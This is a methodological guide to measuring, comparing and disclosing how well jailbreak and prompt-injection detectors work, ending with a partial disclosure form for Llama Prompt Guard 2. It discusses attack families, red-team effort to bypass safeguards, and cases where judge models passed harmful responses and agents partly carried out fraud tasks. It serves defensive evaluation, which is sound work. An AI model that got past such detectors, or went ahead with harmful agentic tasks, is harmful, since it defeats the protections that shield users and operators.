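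Many detectors fail even when attackers have not adapted to them. Chen and colleagues tested 15 detectors on passages from existing test sets, which nobody had tuned to these detectors, and none reached 95% detection.

If a detector does well on every known family of attacks, then copying those attacks will usually fail. This is useful because copying takes little skill. But the results don't show how well the detector will do against an attack that nobody has tried yet.

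### Required levels and hidden tests in sport

Anti-doping laboratories also face opponents who adapt. An athlete who uses a banned drug can change the drug or the dose, or take something to mask it. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits these laboratories. Its *ISL* (2021) sets their rules until the *2027 International Standard for Laboratories (ISL)* (2026) replaces it on 1 January 2027.

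Before any laboratory measures its own detection limit, WADA decides how sensitive the test must be. For banned drugs with no permitted threshold, it sets a minimum required performance level, a concentration that every laboratory must be able to detect. WADA's 2021 rules require mass spectrometry screening tests to detect each drug at half that level or less. This margin ensures that a sample at the required level goes on to a confirmation test, which must identify the drug at some concentration below that level with no more than 5% false negatives. WADA also revises the levels, and a 2022 version replaced the 2019 one, according to LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022*.

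A detector's developer could work in the same order. If an injection that fills 10% of a document could do serious harm, the developer could reject any version with an LOD95 above 5%.

One of WADA's shortcuts would be unsafe for text. When no reference sample of a drug exists, a laboratory may estimate its detection limit from a drug of the same class with a similar structure. MTK's results on two families of added text showed that similar construction is a poor predictor of detection.

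Each year WADA also sends each laboratory at least 15 blind samples, which the laboratory knows are tests with undisclosed contents, and at least five double-blind samples, which look like routine work. Some samples contain no drug, and others contain substances WADA has added to dilute the sample or mask the drug. Where possible, the double-blind samples come from volunteers who took the drug, because urine with the drug added afterward may lack the usual breakdown products. WADA forbids laboratories to tune their instruments for the tests or to discuss blind samples with each other before reporting results.

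A developer can reproduce most of this by mixing test attacks into live traffic, including some that testers have altered to avoid detection. The team that maintains the detector should not know which texts are test attacks.

Under the 2027 standard, WADA's expert group must recommend suspending a laboratory or restricting its work if the laboratory reports three or more independent false negatives on test samples within 12 months, or four or more when routine samples also count. False negatives are independent only if they have unrelated causes.

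A small number of samples can expose only serious problems. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 samples a year, all containing a drug, and its misses are independent. If its true miss rate is 5%, it has about an 8% chance of missing three or more in a year, compared with 79% if the rate is 20%. Developers can detect smaller problems because they can run thousands of hidden tests.

WADA's rules also account for drugs that nobody yet knows to look for. Laboratories can store urine and blood serum or plasma for up to ten years and reanalyse them with newer methods. A detector's operator could likewise keep a sample of unflagged traffic, where privacy rules allow, and rescore it after each update. Reviewers could then check newly flagged texts for attacks that the old version missed. This may be the most useful practice to borrow, because it can find attacks that weren't in the original test set. It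 is a weaker deterrent than in sport, though, because an athlete can face a doping charge years later, while an anonymous user who already has a harmful answer may lose nothing.

The comparison with sport is weakest on feedback. Athletes cannot easily send trial samples to a laboratory to see what it detects, and the 2027 standard even bars laboratories still seeking accreditation from accepting samples directly from athletes. Users of a public chatbot get some feedback on every attempt, and they can rewrite a prompt much faster than anyone can develop a drug. Developers can regain some of the laboratory's advantage by limiting attempts and banning accounts.

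### Explosives detectors after installation

Airport screening also has required levels. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditors, a detection standard specifies the prohibited items, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, can take years to put a new standard into effect.

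ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Estimating Limits of Detection in Trace Detectors* (2026) covers machines that analyse swabs for traces of explosives or drugs. ASTM defines its limit, LOD90, as the smallest mass on a swab for which there is 90% confidence that the machine will detect the substance at least 90% of the time and raise no alarm on at least 90% of blanks. For a text detector that answers only yes or no, 22 straight detections would support the claim about the detection rate. LOD90 also allows false alarms on up to 10% of blanks, which is far too many for a detector that blocks chatbot requests.

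A related ASTM practice (2021) scores explosives detectors on eight types of explosive formulation alongside a standard background material. The minimum acceptable score is 80. Using the same background material makes detectors easier to compare, but it may not resemble what travellers carry.

A machine that meets a standard before installation can later stop meeting it. NIST notes that trace detectors can degrade even with preventative maintenance, and recommends the detection limit as a sensitive indicator of performance. GAO found that TSA tested equipment before installing it but did not fully test it afterwards. When the Department of Homeland Security evaluated airport equipment in 2015 and 2016, some machines that screen for trace explosives and bottled liquids were not performing as intended. GAO reported in October 2023 that TSA still did not ensure that installed equipment met the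 requirements. The text that a software detector screens changes over time, so a detector that passed its tests at launch needs the same later checks, even though software does not wear out.

Explosives screening is also more secretive than most chemistry. For security reasons, an earlier edition of the test method, which ASTM (2020) lists as historical, rules out open publication of detection limits for explosives. Developers writing a disclosure face a similar choice about whether to publish their classifiers' blind spots.

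### Measuring the effort to find an attack

Required levels and hidden tests still depend on someone knowing what to test for. A developer can instead measure how much work it takes to find a successful attack. Skilled testers try to get past the system, and the developer records their hours, attempts and experience. Unlike results from a fixed test set, this measurement reflects adaptation, because the testers can adapt as they go.

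The developer should report both the hours spent on testing and the number of attempts, because a program can make far more attempts in an hour than a person can, and an expert may need only a few to succeed. The developer should also state what counted as a success and what feedback the testers received.

Data on how much effort it takes to break a system resemble survival times in medicine. When a study ends while a patient is still alive, researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. When a tester stops after 45 hours without success, they likewise know only that success would have taken that tester more than 45 hours. Statisticians call such observations censored, and leaving them out makes a system look easier to break than it is.

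Suppose ten testers each have up to 45 hours. Two succeed, after 10 and 30 hours, and the other eight stop at 45. Together they have worked 10 + 30 + 8 × 45 = 400 hours.

The simplest model assumes that every tester has the same constant success rate, λ per hour. The chance of working t hours without success is then e^(−λt), and the likelihood of the full result is proportional to λ² × e^(−400λ). This is highest when

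λ = successes / total hours = 2 / 400 = 0.005 per hour

The testers averaged one success per 200 hours. A developer who counted only the hours of the two successful testers would have reported an average of 20 hours, which is too short by a factor of ten.

With only two successes, the estimate is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.242 to 7.22, and dividing by 400 gives the range for the hourly rate:

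| | Lower limit for the rate | Estimate | Upper limit for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per hour | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Hours per success | 1,650 | 200 | 55 |
| Chance that one person succeeds within 40 hours | 2.4% | 18% | 51% |
| Chance that at least one of ten people does | 22% | 86% | 99.9% |

The last row matters for a public product because an attack that takes one person weeks to find may turn up quickly if many people are looking. Once someone publishes it, the next attacker may need only minutes. The 200-hour figure therefore applies only to the first discovery.

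More successes narrow the interval. With 20 successes in 4,000 hours, the estimate would still be 200 hours, but the interval would run from about 130 to 330. If nobody had succeeded in the original 400 hours, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that a success takes at least 133 hours on average.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Testers may improve as they learn about the system, or they may run out of ideas. No tester in the example worked longer than 45 hours, so 200 hours is an extrapolation. Without the assumption, we can conclude only that 80% of testers had not succeeded by 45 hours. The two who succeeded may have been the most experienced, which would make one average for all ten misleading. A developer with enough testers should report results for novices and experts separately.

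Measurements of effort depend on which testers took part, so the problem of an unrepresentative sample remains. Real attackers may have more skill, more time or better software than the people a developer hires. Even so, "experts needed about 200 hours" is closer to what a customer wants to know about a determined attacker than a detection rate on last year's jailbreaks.

### Grading what testers find

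A rate of one success per 200 hours counts every successful jailbreak equally, whether it produces a mildly inappropriate answer or helps with a serious crime. Two published frameworks help developers put such findings in context, one by organising the evidence about a system's safeguards and the other by grading individual jailbreaks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

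1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are meant to stop and what the developer assumes.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that maintain protection over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

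The evidence can include tests on existing datasets, attacks by human testers (red-teaming) and automated tests of robustness. A detection limit belongs with the dataset tests, and an effort estimate belongs with red-teaming. The AI Security Institute also recommends that outsiders gather or assess the evidence. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of the kind of argument a developer could make. The five steps do not include a scale for the severity of a jailbreak.

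In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale for cybersecurity, together with details of the classifiers that protect its Claude Fable 5 model. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What reviewers rate | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | A score of zero ends the grading at the lowest level |
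| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Full score if it is public; zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

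The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

Effort tests could help score the last two axes, but small tests may not be precise enough to determine the score. In the example above, the interval of 55 to 1,650 hours per success runs from less than two weeks of full-time work to about ten months. The jailbreak would be fairly easy to discover at the low end and would meet the description for a score of zero at the high end.

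Each severity grade needs a date, because the grade can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real and serious software vulnerability. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and scores CJS-0. Severity can also rise, because publishing a confidential technique raises its discoverability score.

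### When a result expires

A detection limit also needs a date and a list of events that end its validity early. WADA requires each laboratory to define in advance which changes, such as a new detection technique, call for full revalidation and which, such as an upgraded instrument or an added substance, call for partial revalidation. The AI Security Institute counts the discovery of new ways around safeguards as an outside development that can affect what users get from an AI model.

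A developer could publish a list like this one:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The detector, or a model it is built on, changes | The threshold, then the detection curve and the family counts |
| The protected model changes | Effort tests, and any test that counts only successful attacks |
| A new attack family appears | Tests on that family, as a new row in the blind-spot table |
| The product accepts a new language or format | False-positive and detection tests on that kind of text |
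| Someone confirms a serious miss in service | The severity grade, and tests on similar attacks |
| Misses on hidden tests rise | The tests that cover the likely cause |
| An agreed period passes | The whole validation |

Changing the protected model does not affect the scores of a detector that reads only the prompt, but attacks that used to fail against the model may now work. A detector that reads the model's internal signals is more vulnerable to such changes, because an update can also make its threshold unreliable, as happened in Shire and Kim's tests.

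The developer also has to decide how large a rise in misses should trigger a review. For drugs with a permitted threshold, anti-doping laboratories plot quality-control results on charts with warning limits, often two or three standard deviations from the expected value. Suppose a developer sends 200 independent hidden attacks through the detector each month, and the validated miss rate is 5%. The expected number of misses is 10, with a standard deviation of

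√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1

A limit three standard deviations above the average is 19.2, so 20 or more misses in a month would trigger a review. If nothing had changed, this would happen in about 0.3% of months. If the miss rate had doubled to 10%, it would happen in just over half of months, so the developer would usually notice the change within two or three months.

The chart covers only the attacks in the hidden set. If real attackers switch to new attacks, the number of misses on the old ones may stay at 10 a month while the detector misses most of the new ones. The developer should keep the original set for comparison and run a second set that adds attacks from testers, outside reports and rescored traffic as they come in.

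## Comparing results between laboratories

A customer who tests a detector may find that it misses more attacks than its developer reported. The customer and developer may have used different texts or run the software differently, or the gap may be due to chance. Comparing results from several laboratories can identify the cause, whereas repeating either test will not.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

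Repeatability is the spread of results when one operator repeats a method on the same material, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories use the same method with their own staff and equipment. Currie describes repeatability as the best precision a laboratory can achieve internally, so a realistic statement of uncertainty has to allow for more variation than repeatability captures.

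Repeatability can also look better than it is. Currie warns that successive readings from an instrument show only how steady the instrument is, because they are not independent tests of the whole method. Scoring the same file twice with a detector is an extreme case of this problem.

Repeating a test within one laboratory cannot reveal an error that affects every repeat. If one team's software cuts every text at 512 tokens, it will miss any payload that comes later, and the team will get the same low detection rate every time. If seven other teams test the detector without the cut, the low result will stand out. In Currie's terms, a fixed bias within one laboratory becomes a random error across laboratories, and the trial can measure it. The trial cannot reveal an error that all the laboratories share, so eight teams that use the same wrong labels may agree closely on a wrong result.

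### Testing the method or the laboratories

IUPAC's *Interlaboratory studies* distinguishes exercises by their purpose. A collaborative trial measures how well a method performs by having every laboratory follow the same written protocol. A proficiency test measures how well each laboratory performs using the method of its choice.

In a collaborative trial, eight teams could measure one detector's LOD50 by following the same instructions. If their results differed widely, the instructions would probably need to be more specific. In a proficiency test, an organizer could send the same texts to eight companies that evaluate detectors to find out which of them report reliable error rates.

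Both kinds of exercise work best when participants can't recognise the test samples. Currie says a common failure is that samples are "not totally blind". Analysts may recognise them by their appearance or delivery date and treat them differently without realising it. A detector processes every file the same way, but the people running it may handle some files differently. A team that knows a file contains an attack may investigate a miss, find a formatting problem and run the file again, but leave the correct results unchecked. The organisers can prevent this by giving files neutral names, mixing in harmless texts and collecting all scores before releasing the labels.

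### A detection limit from several laboratories

The ISO specification that defines LOD50 and LOD95 also describes how to measure their reproducibility. It requires at least eight laboratories, four concentrations and eight tests per concentration in each laboratory, for a total of 256 tests. For more reliable results, it recommends eight laboratories, five concentrations and 12 tests per concentration, for a total of 480. With more laboratories, each can run fewer tests.

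ISO's condition that at least two concentrations should give detection rates between 20% and 80% can be hard to meet, as its own example shows. Eighteen laboratories tested corn products for gluten, with ten tests at each of four concentrations:

| Gluten (mg/kg) | Positive results out of 180 | Rate of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.42 | 177 | 98.3% |
| 5.48 | 178 | 98.9% |
| 9.38 | 180 | 100% |

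The results support the trial's main claim, that the method detects gluten well below the legally relevant 20 mg/kg. But detection rose from almost none of the samples to almost all of them between the first two concentrations tested, with no tests in between. When a trial includes no concentration with a detection rate between 20% and 80%, ISO treats the calculated reproducibility as only an estimate.

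To describe differences between laboratories, ISO adds a factor a to the probability-of-detection curve. For laboratory i,

POD = H + (L − H) / (1 + (x / (aᵢ × C))^B)

A typical laboratory has a factor of 1. A laboratory with a factor of 2 needs twice the concentration to reach the same detection rate, so its LOD50 and LOD95 are twice as high. ISO assumes that the natural logarithm of the factor, aᵢ, follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ. Using the logarithm keeps the predicted limits from falling below zero.

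Take the invented detector from the discussion of the curve, with H at 98%. In a typical laboratory, its LOD50 is 5.1% and its LOD95 is 28%. About 95% of laboratories have a factor between e^(−1.96σ) and e^(1.96σ), which gives these ranges:

| σ | LOD50 in 95% of laboratories | LOD95 in 95% of laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2% to 6.1% | 23% to 34% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% to 11% | 13% to 61% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% to 24% | 5.8% to over 100% |

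A payload can't fill more than 100% of a text, so at a σ of 0.8 some laboratories would never reach 95% detection. Even at a σ of 0.4, the single figure of 28% would mislead many customers, because a laboratory at the upper end of the range would detect only 85% of attacks whose payload fills that share of the text.

ISO gives a similar reason for reporting both the average limit and its spread. A method for detecting bacteria might have an average limit of 3 colony-forming units per millilitre but a much higher limit in some laboratories. If the validation study found a limit of 3, routine users would not know about the occasional failures. If it happened to find a limit of 300, the method would fail validation despite its good average performance.

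Eight laboratories give only a rough estimate of σ. If a trial measured each laboratory's limit exactly and found a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval for the true value would still run from about 0.26 to 0.81.

### What can differ when the software is the same

Two chemistry laboratories have different instruments, while two detector laboratories can download the same file. They can still get different results for several reasons:

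| What differs | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|
| Version | An update, or a compressed copy of the model, gives different scores |
| Template | The detector reads different instructions or markers around the text |
| Truncation | One team cuts off the end of a long text, and another scans it in segments |
| Sampling settings | A detector that generates its verdict in words may change its answer |
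| Labels | Teams disagree about which texts are attacks |
| Judge model | Teams that count only successful attacks include different ones |

Some of these differences break the assumption behind ISO's curve that laboratories differ only in the factor a and share the same L, H and B. A team that mislabels harmless texts as attacks will measure a lower H, and a team with a lower threshold will measure a higher L. If labelling errors reduced H from 98% to 94% in one laboratory, that laboratory would find no LOD95. ISO advises checking the assumption by plotting each laboratory's curve.

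In ISO's conventional design, conditions vary between laboratories by chance, so the trial measures the total spread in results but not its causes. In a factorial design, the organisers vary some conditions on purpose, for example by running half the tests with one batch of reagents and half with another. They can then measure how much each condition contributes to the spread, and they need fewer laboratories.

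The organisers could use a factorial design to test two versions of a detector, two templates and two rules for long texts. One team can run all eight combinations on the same texts. Comparing the four runs that use one template with the four that use the other gives the average effect of the template, and the same eight runs also give the effects of the version and the long-text rule. They can also show whether a template causes problems with only one version. A factorial design can't measure the effect of a factor that nobody thought to vary, so it does not fully replace a trial with independent teams.

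### Joint exercises by AI institutes

The closest examples in AI are three joint exercises run by members of a network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The exercises tested general-purpose language models and software agents, not jailbreak or injection detectors, so the results don't measure detection limits. However, they show why teams can disagree about the same software.

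Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the language model Llama-3.1 405B. Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write.

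After the corrections, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, although the model itself had not changed. The corrected results are better estimates of the model's ability, but the original gap is more useful for judging how far independent teams might disagree.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts and got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. The American institute, which asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time on detailed instructions, had the highest score. Because it did both, the comparison with the others can't show how much each contributed.

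The second exercise, in February 2025, mainly compared labels. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and annotators from the participating countries checked a judge model's labels. In six of the ten languages, the annotators and the judge model disagreed on more than 5% of responses. The highest rate was 18.9%, in Japanese.

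The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge often accepted. In one Japanese test of 400 responses, annotators rejected 81, but the judge rejected only 41 of those. For the second model, annotators rejected 30 and the judge rejected 11 of those. The judge never rejected a response that the annotators accepted, so every error made the models look safer.

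The annotators in the Japanese test could see which model had written each response and what the judge had decided. The Japanese team acknowledges that hiding this information could make the assessments fairer. Annotators who see a verdict may be inclined to agree with it, so their true disagreement with the judge could be larger. The human labels were also uncertain, since Korea's four reviewers disagreed substantially on several responses and sometimes changed their own decisions on a second review.

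Translation also changed some of the test samples. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". In a chemical trial, the organisers send every laboratory portions of the same material. Translated prompts are not the same material, so a difference in results between languages may come from the prompt as well as the model.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe two sets of tests in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the set covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information, human annotators checked the verdicts of two judge models in nine languages. This time, the organisers kept those verdicts off the main annotation sheet, though annotators could still consult them. Depending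 on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. These figures are higher than those in the second exercise, but the tasks and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the new procedure had.

Some disagreements were about the task itself, as when the judges classified a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

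The other tests, on cybersecurity, came closer to a factorial design. The UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran two models under common settings. They then changed the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), the prompts, the tools or the limit on text length, usually one at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. Seah and colleagues suggest that other sampling settings, which limited Model F to more likely words, may explain the difference. If a trial fixed the temperature but not those settings, laboratories could therefore still get different results.

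Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, reports that the agents encountered such faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks in other ways, so the faults did not necessarily cause the failures.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, exact code, prompt templates and scoring settings, to keep full logs, and to check judge models against human labels. It notes that providers may offer the same model with different context lengths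 or levels of compression, and that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero.

Most of this advice would help a detector trial too, but the document is mainly about measuring what models can do. It explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, including automated ones.

### A possible trial for detectors

A brief search found no published trial in which several laboratories tested the same jailbreak or injection detector. Researchers have compared detectors with each other, as in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, which benchmarks a range of jailbreak defences. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, scored one detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, dividing the data into five parts to check how results varied. These studies can show which detector did better in one team's tests, but not how much another team's results would differ.

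A first collaborative trial could test one detector on one kind of injection in English documents. IUPAC's *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of collaborative studies* (1988) recommends first improving a method in at least one laboratory, to avoid wasting an expensive trial on a method that isn't ready. A pilot could run the eight combinations of version, template and rule for long texts. The organisers would then fix these settings in the written protocol and choose five payload shares.

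If the payload makes up 0.5%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 50% of a document, the invented detector above would have an expected detection rate of about 2%, 20%, 50%, 79% or 97%, respectively. If every payload is 100 tokens long, the documents range from 20,000 tokens down to 200.

Identical software, settings and files should give nearly identical scores, so a trial that used only shared texts would make reproducibility look almost perfect. Each laboratory should therefore score two sets:

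- a common set from the organisers, with fixed thresholds and hidden labels
- a set that the laboratory builds itself from the protocol, with its own payloads, documents and thresholds

Different scores on the common set would suggest a difference in the software or its settings, which the laboratories could find by comparing scores file by file. If the laboratories' scores agreed on the common set but their detection limits differed on their own sets, the likely cause would be their choice of texts, labels or thresholds. The organisers should publish the first results even if a laboratory later corrects an error, because the corrected results would hide some of the variation between laboratories.

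ISO's 12 tests per level would be too few here, because chance alone could move a laboratory's LOD50 for the invented detector up or down by a factor of about 1.45. With 60 attacks per level, that factor falls to about 1.18. Each set would also need harmless documents of every length, and 400 per length would be enough to set a rough threshold at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Part of the trial | Proposal |
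|---|---|
| Participants | Eight laboratories, such as the developer, two customers, two public institutes, two universities and a commercial tester |
| Samples in each set | 300 attacks and 2,000 harmless documents |
| Pilot | Eight runs of the common set, or 18,400 scores |
| Main trial | Two sets in each of eight laboratories, or 36,800 scores |
| Computing | About 300 million tokens, or $300 at an assumed $1 per million |
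| Staff | 40 days for the organisers and 15 for each laboratory, or $128,000 at an assumed $800 a day |

The prices and working times are assumed, but staff would clearly cost far more than computing. Most staff time would go into writing the protocol, building the sets and checking labels. Adding more attacks of the same kind would therefore cost little if software could generate them, but adding another laboratory would cost about $12,000 in staff time.

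The main results would be the average LOD50 and LOD95, the spread between laboratories with its confidence interval, and a curve for each laboratory. The organisers could later turn the same materials into a proficiency test by sending new texts with hidden labels to companies that test detectors and letting each use its own procedure.

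## Writing the disclosure

A customer needs the results of all these procedures in one place. The form below has ten fields. Each copy covers one version of a detector at one threshold, so a product with different thresholds for prompts and documents needs two copies.

### The ten fields

| Field | What to enter | The entry is unacceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | Exact version, rule for long texts, languages, unit scored, definition of an attack | It names a product without a version, or omits what the detector is not meant to find |
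| Threshold and blanks | The threshold, its target false-positive rate, and the number, source and date of the harmless texts | It gives no threshold, or the developer checked the threshold only on the texts used to set it |
| False-positive rate by kind of text | One row per kind, worst first, with counts and intervals | It gives only an average, or omits a kind of text the product handles |
| Detection limit | LOD50 and LOD95 as payload shares, with the curve, or a statement that the detector never reaches them | It gives a limit without a false-positive rate, or beyond the shares tested |
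| Use of scores | Whether users can read a score as a probability, over what range and at what share of attacks | It rests on a pooled calibration error alone |
| Recovery test | Flag rates for the payload alone, the untouched host, the host with the payload and the host with a harmless insert | It omits the harmless insert |
| Blind-spot table | Independent tests, detection rate, interval and false-positive rate for each attack family | It omits untested families, or counts rewordings as independent tests |
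| Threat model | What attackers know, how many attempts they get, how long testers needed and how severe their findings were | It presents results on published attacks as evidence about attackers who adapt |
| Variation between laboratories | The spread of the detection limit across independent teams | It presents one team's repeated runs as reproducibility |
| Expiry date | A date, and the events that end validity sooner | It has a date but no events, or neither |

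Even a small developer can fill in the scope, threshold, false-positive rates and expiry date without running any attacks. The developer should write "not tested" for any test that nobody ran, and "not applicable", with the reason, for any test that does not suit the product. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical language models, has a checklist that works this way and also shows where to find each item in the paper. A detector's form could similarly link each entry to its data.

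The version given in a disclosure has to include the classifier's configuration. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared two configurations of one defence. The first wrongly flagged 92 harmless records and the second 178, with only 35 in common. The second also caught 97% of one type of attack, against 60% for the first. The paper's audit also found a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls among the records labelled harmless, which is a reason for a disclosure to state who checked the harmless records used as blanks.

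*AgentRedBench* (2026) gives a good example of a false-positive entry. Its detector flagged none of 110 harmless tool responses that had the same structure as the attacks, which puts an upper limit of 2.7% on the false-positive rate for such responses. It flagged one of 404 synthetic harmless responses. An entry of "0%" would have left out both the upper limit and the difference between the two kinds of text.

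Tehabsim and colleagues state in their threat model that the attacker submits published jailbreaks, has no access to the detector and does not adapt to it, so readers can see that the results don't cover stronger attackers.

An expiry event should be something a developer can check. Shire and Kim count a threshold as damaged when the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less, and a developer could apply that rule in a monthly check on stored harmless texts. Automatic monitors help but can't replace an expiry date. In Leong's tests, the monitors raised an alarm after 91.5% of the shifts in traffic and in 5.6% of the comparison streams with no shift.

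### A specimen for Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M)

Meta's model card and three outside evaluations provide enough information to fill in part of the form for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Some of the results come from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments for testing software agents. "Not reported" means the information is in neither the card nor these evaluations.

| Field | Entry | Source |
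|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M. Labels a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Reads 512 tokens at a time; users must split longer texts. Tested in eight languages | Meta |
| Threshold and blanks | Threshold: not reported. Harmless texts: part of a private benchmark, number and kinds not reported | Meta |
| False-positive rate by kind of text | From 0% to 19.2% (first table below) | Outside evaluations |
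| Detection limit | Not reported | None |
| Use of scores | For flagging only. Missed attacks score close to zero, so a low score is not evidence of safety | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Recovery test | Contracts only. Flagged 2 of 4 conventional payloads alone, 90% of clean contracts containing those two, and none containing a harmless insert. Flagged none of 5 payloads in legal language alone | Heimann and colleagues |
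| Blind-spot table | From 10.4% to 99.0% detected (second table below) | Meta and outside evaluations |
| Threat model | Explicit, known attack patterns. Meta warns that attackers may find ways around the detector. Effort needed: not reported | Meta |
| Variation between laboratories | Not reported | None |
| Expiry date | Not reported | None |

The intervals in the next two tables are calculated from the published rates and sample sizes, except those for *Confidently Wrong* in the second table, which the study reports.

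| Harmless text | Threshold | Texts | Flagged | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with words typical of attacks | 0.004 | 339 | 19.2% | 15% to 24% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection | 0.004 | 398 | 16.6% | 13% to 21% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Emails and tables | 0.004 | 778 | 14.5% | 12% to 17% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| A company's contracts | 0.5 | 683 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.1% | Heimann and colleagues |
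| AgentDojo tool outputs | 0.5 | 339 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 2.1% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| Public contracts | 0.5 | 510 | 0.2% | 0% to 1.1% | Heimann and colleagues |
| Web pages, emails and software documentation | 0.5 | 7,504 | 0.1% | Up to 0.3% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 0.5 | 1,533 | 0% | Up to 0.2% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |

Much of the difference between the top three rows and the rest probably comes from the threshold. Meta doesn't say which threshold produced its headline detection rate of 97.5%. Its sample code picks whichever label scores higher, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, so a customer who copies the code can't tell whether the 97.5% applies. The range may also be wider than the table suggests, since Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of the clean synthetic papers in *LongPIBench*.

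| Attacks | Tests, at most | Detected | 95% interval | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in emails, tables and code (BIPIA) | 2,435 | 10.4% | 9% to 12% | 1% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| Instructions planted in a company's contracts | 540 | 21.3% | 18% to 25% | 1% | Heimann and colleagues |
| Planted hijacks | 150 | 30.7% | 23% to 38% | 14.5% | *Confidently Wrong* |
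| Direct injections | 263 | 46.8% | 41% to 53% | 1% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Instructions planted in τ-bench product names | 584 | 57.9% | 54% to 62% | 1% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| AgentDojo injections, three templates | 432 | 69.4% | 65% to 74% | 1% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| Planted scams and misinformation | 60 | 78.3% | 67% to 88% | 14.5% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| AgentDojo injections, five other templates | 720 | 78.8% | 76% to 82% | 1% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
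| Jailbreaks from a public collection | 396 | 99.0% | 98% to 99.7% | 16.6% | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Jailbreaks from Meta's private benchmark | Not reported | 97.5% | Not reported | 1% | Meta |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Not reported | Not reported | None | None | None |

Meta's 97.5% is near the top of this range. Some of the low rows may fall outside the narrow definition of an attack that Meta adopted for this version. But Meta says in the same card that both Prompt Guard 2 models detect prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, so a buyer could reasonably expect planted instructions to count. A list of what is out of scope would make clear whether they do.

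The specimen would fail several of the form's own requirements. *Passing the Test You Trained On* set its 1% thresholds on the same harmless texts it used for evaluation, which slightly favours the detector. Many of the intervals are also too narrow. The 584 tests in the τ-bench row use only 62 different attack instructions, and an interval based on 62 tests would run from about 45% to 70%. The contract row uses only nine payloads.

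The two BIPIA-based evaluations can't fill the field for variation between laboratories either, because they used different attacks and allowed different false-positive rates. One found a detection rate of 10.4%, and the other found rates of 30.7% and 78.3%.

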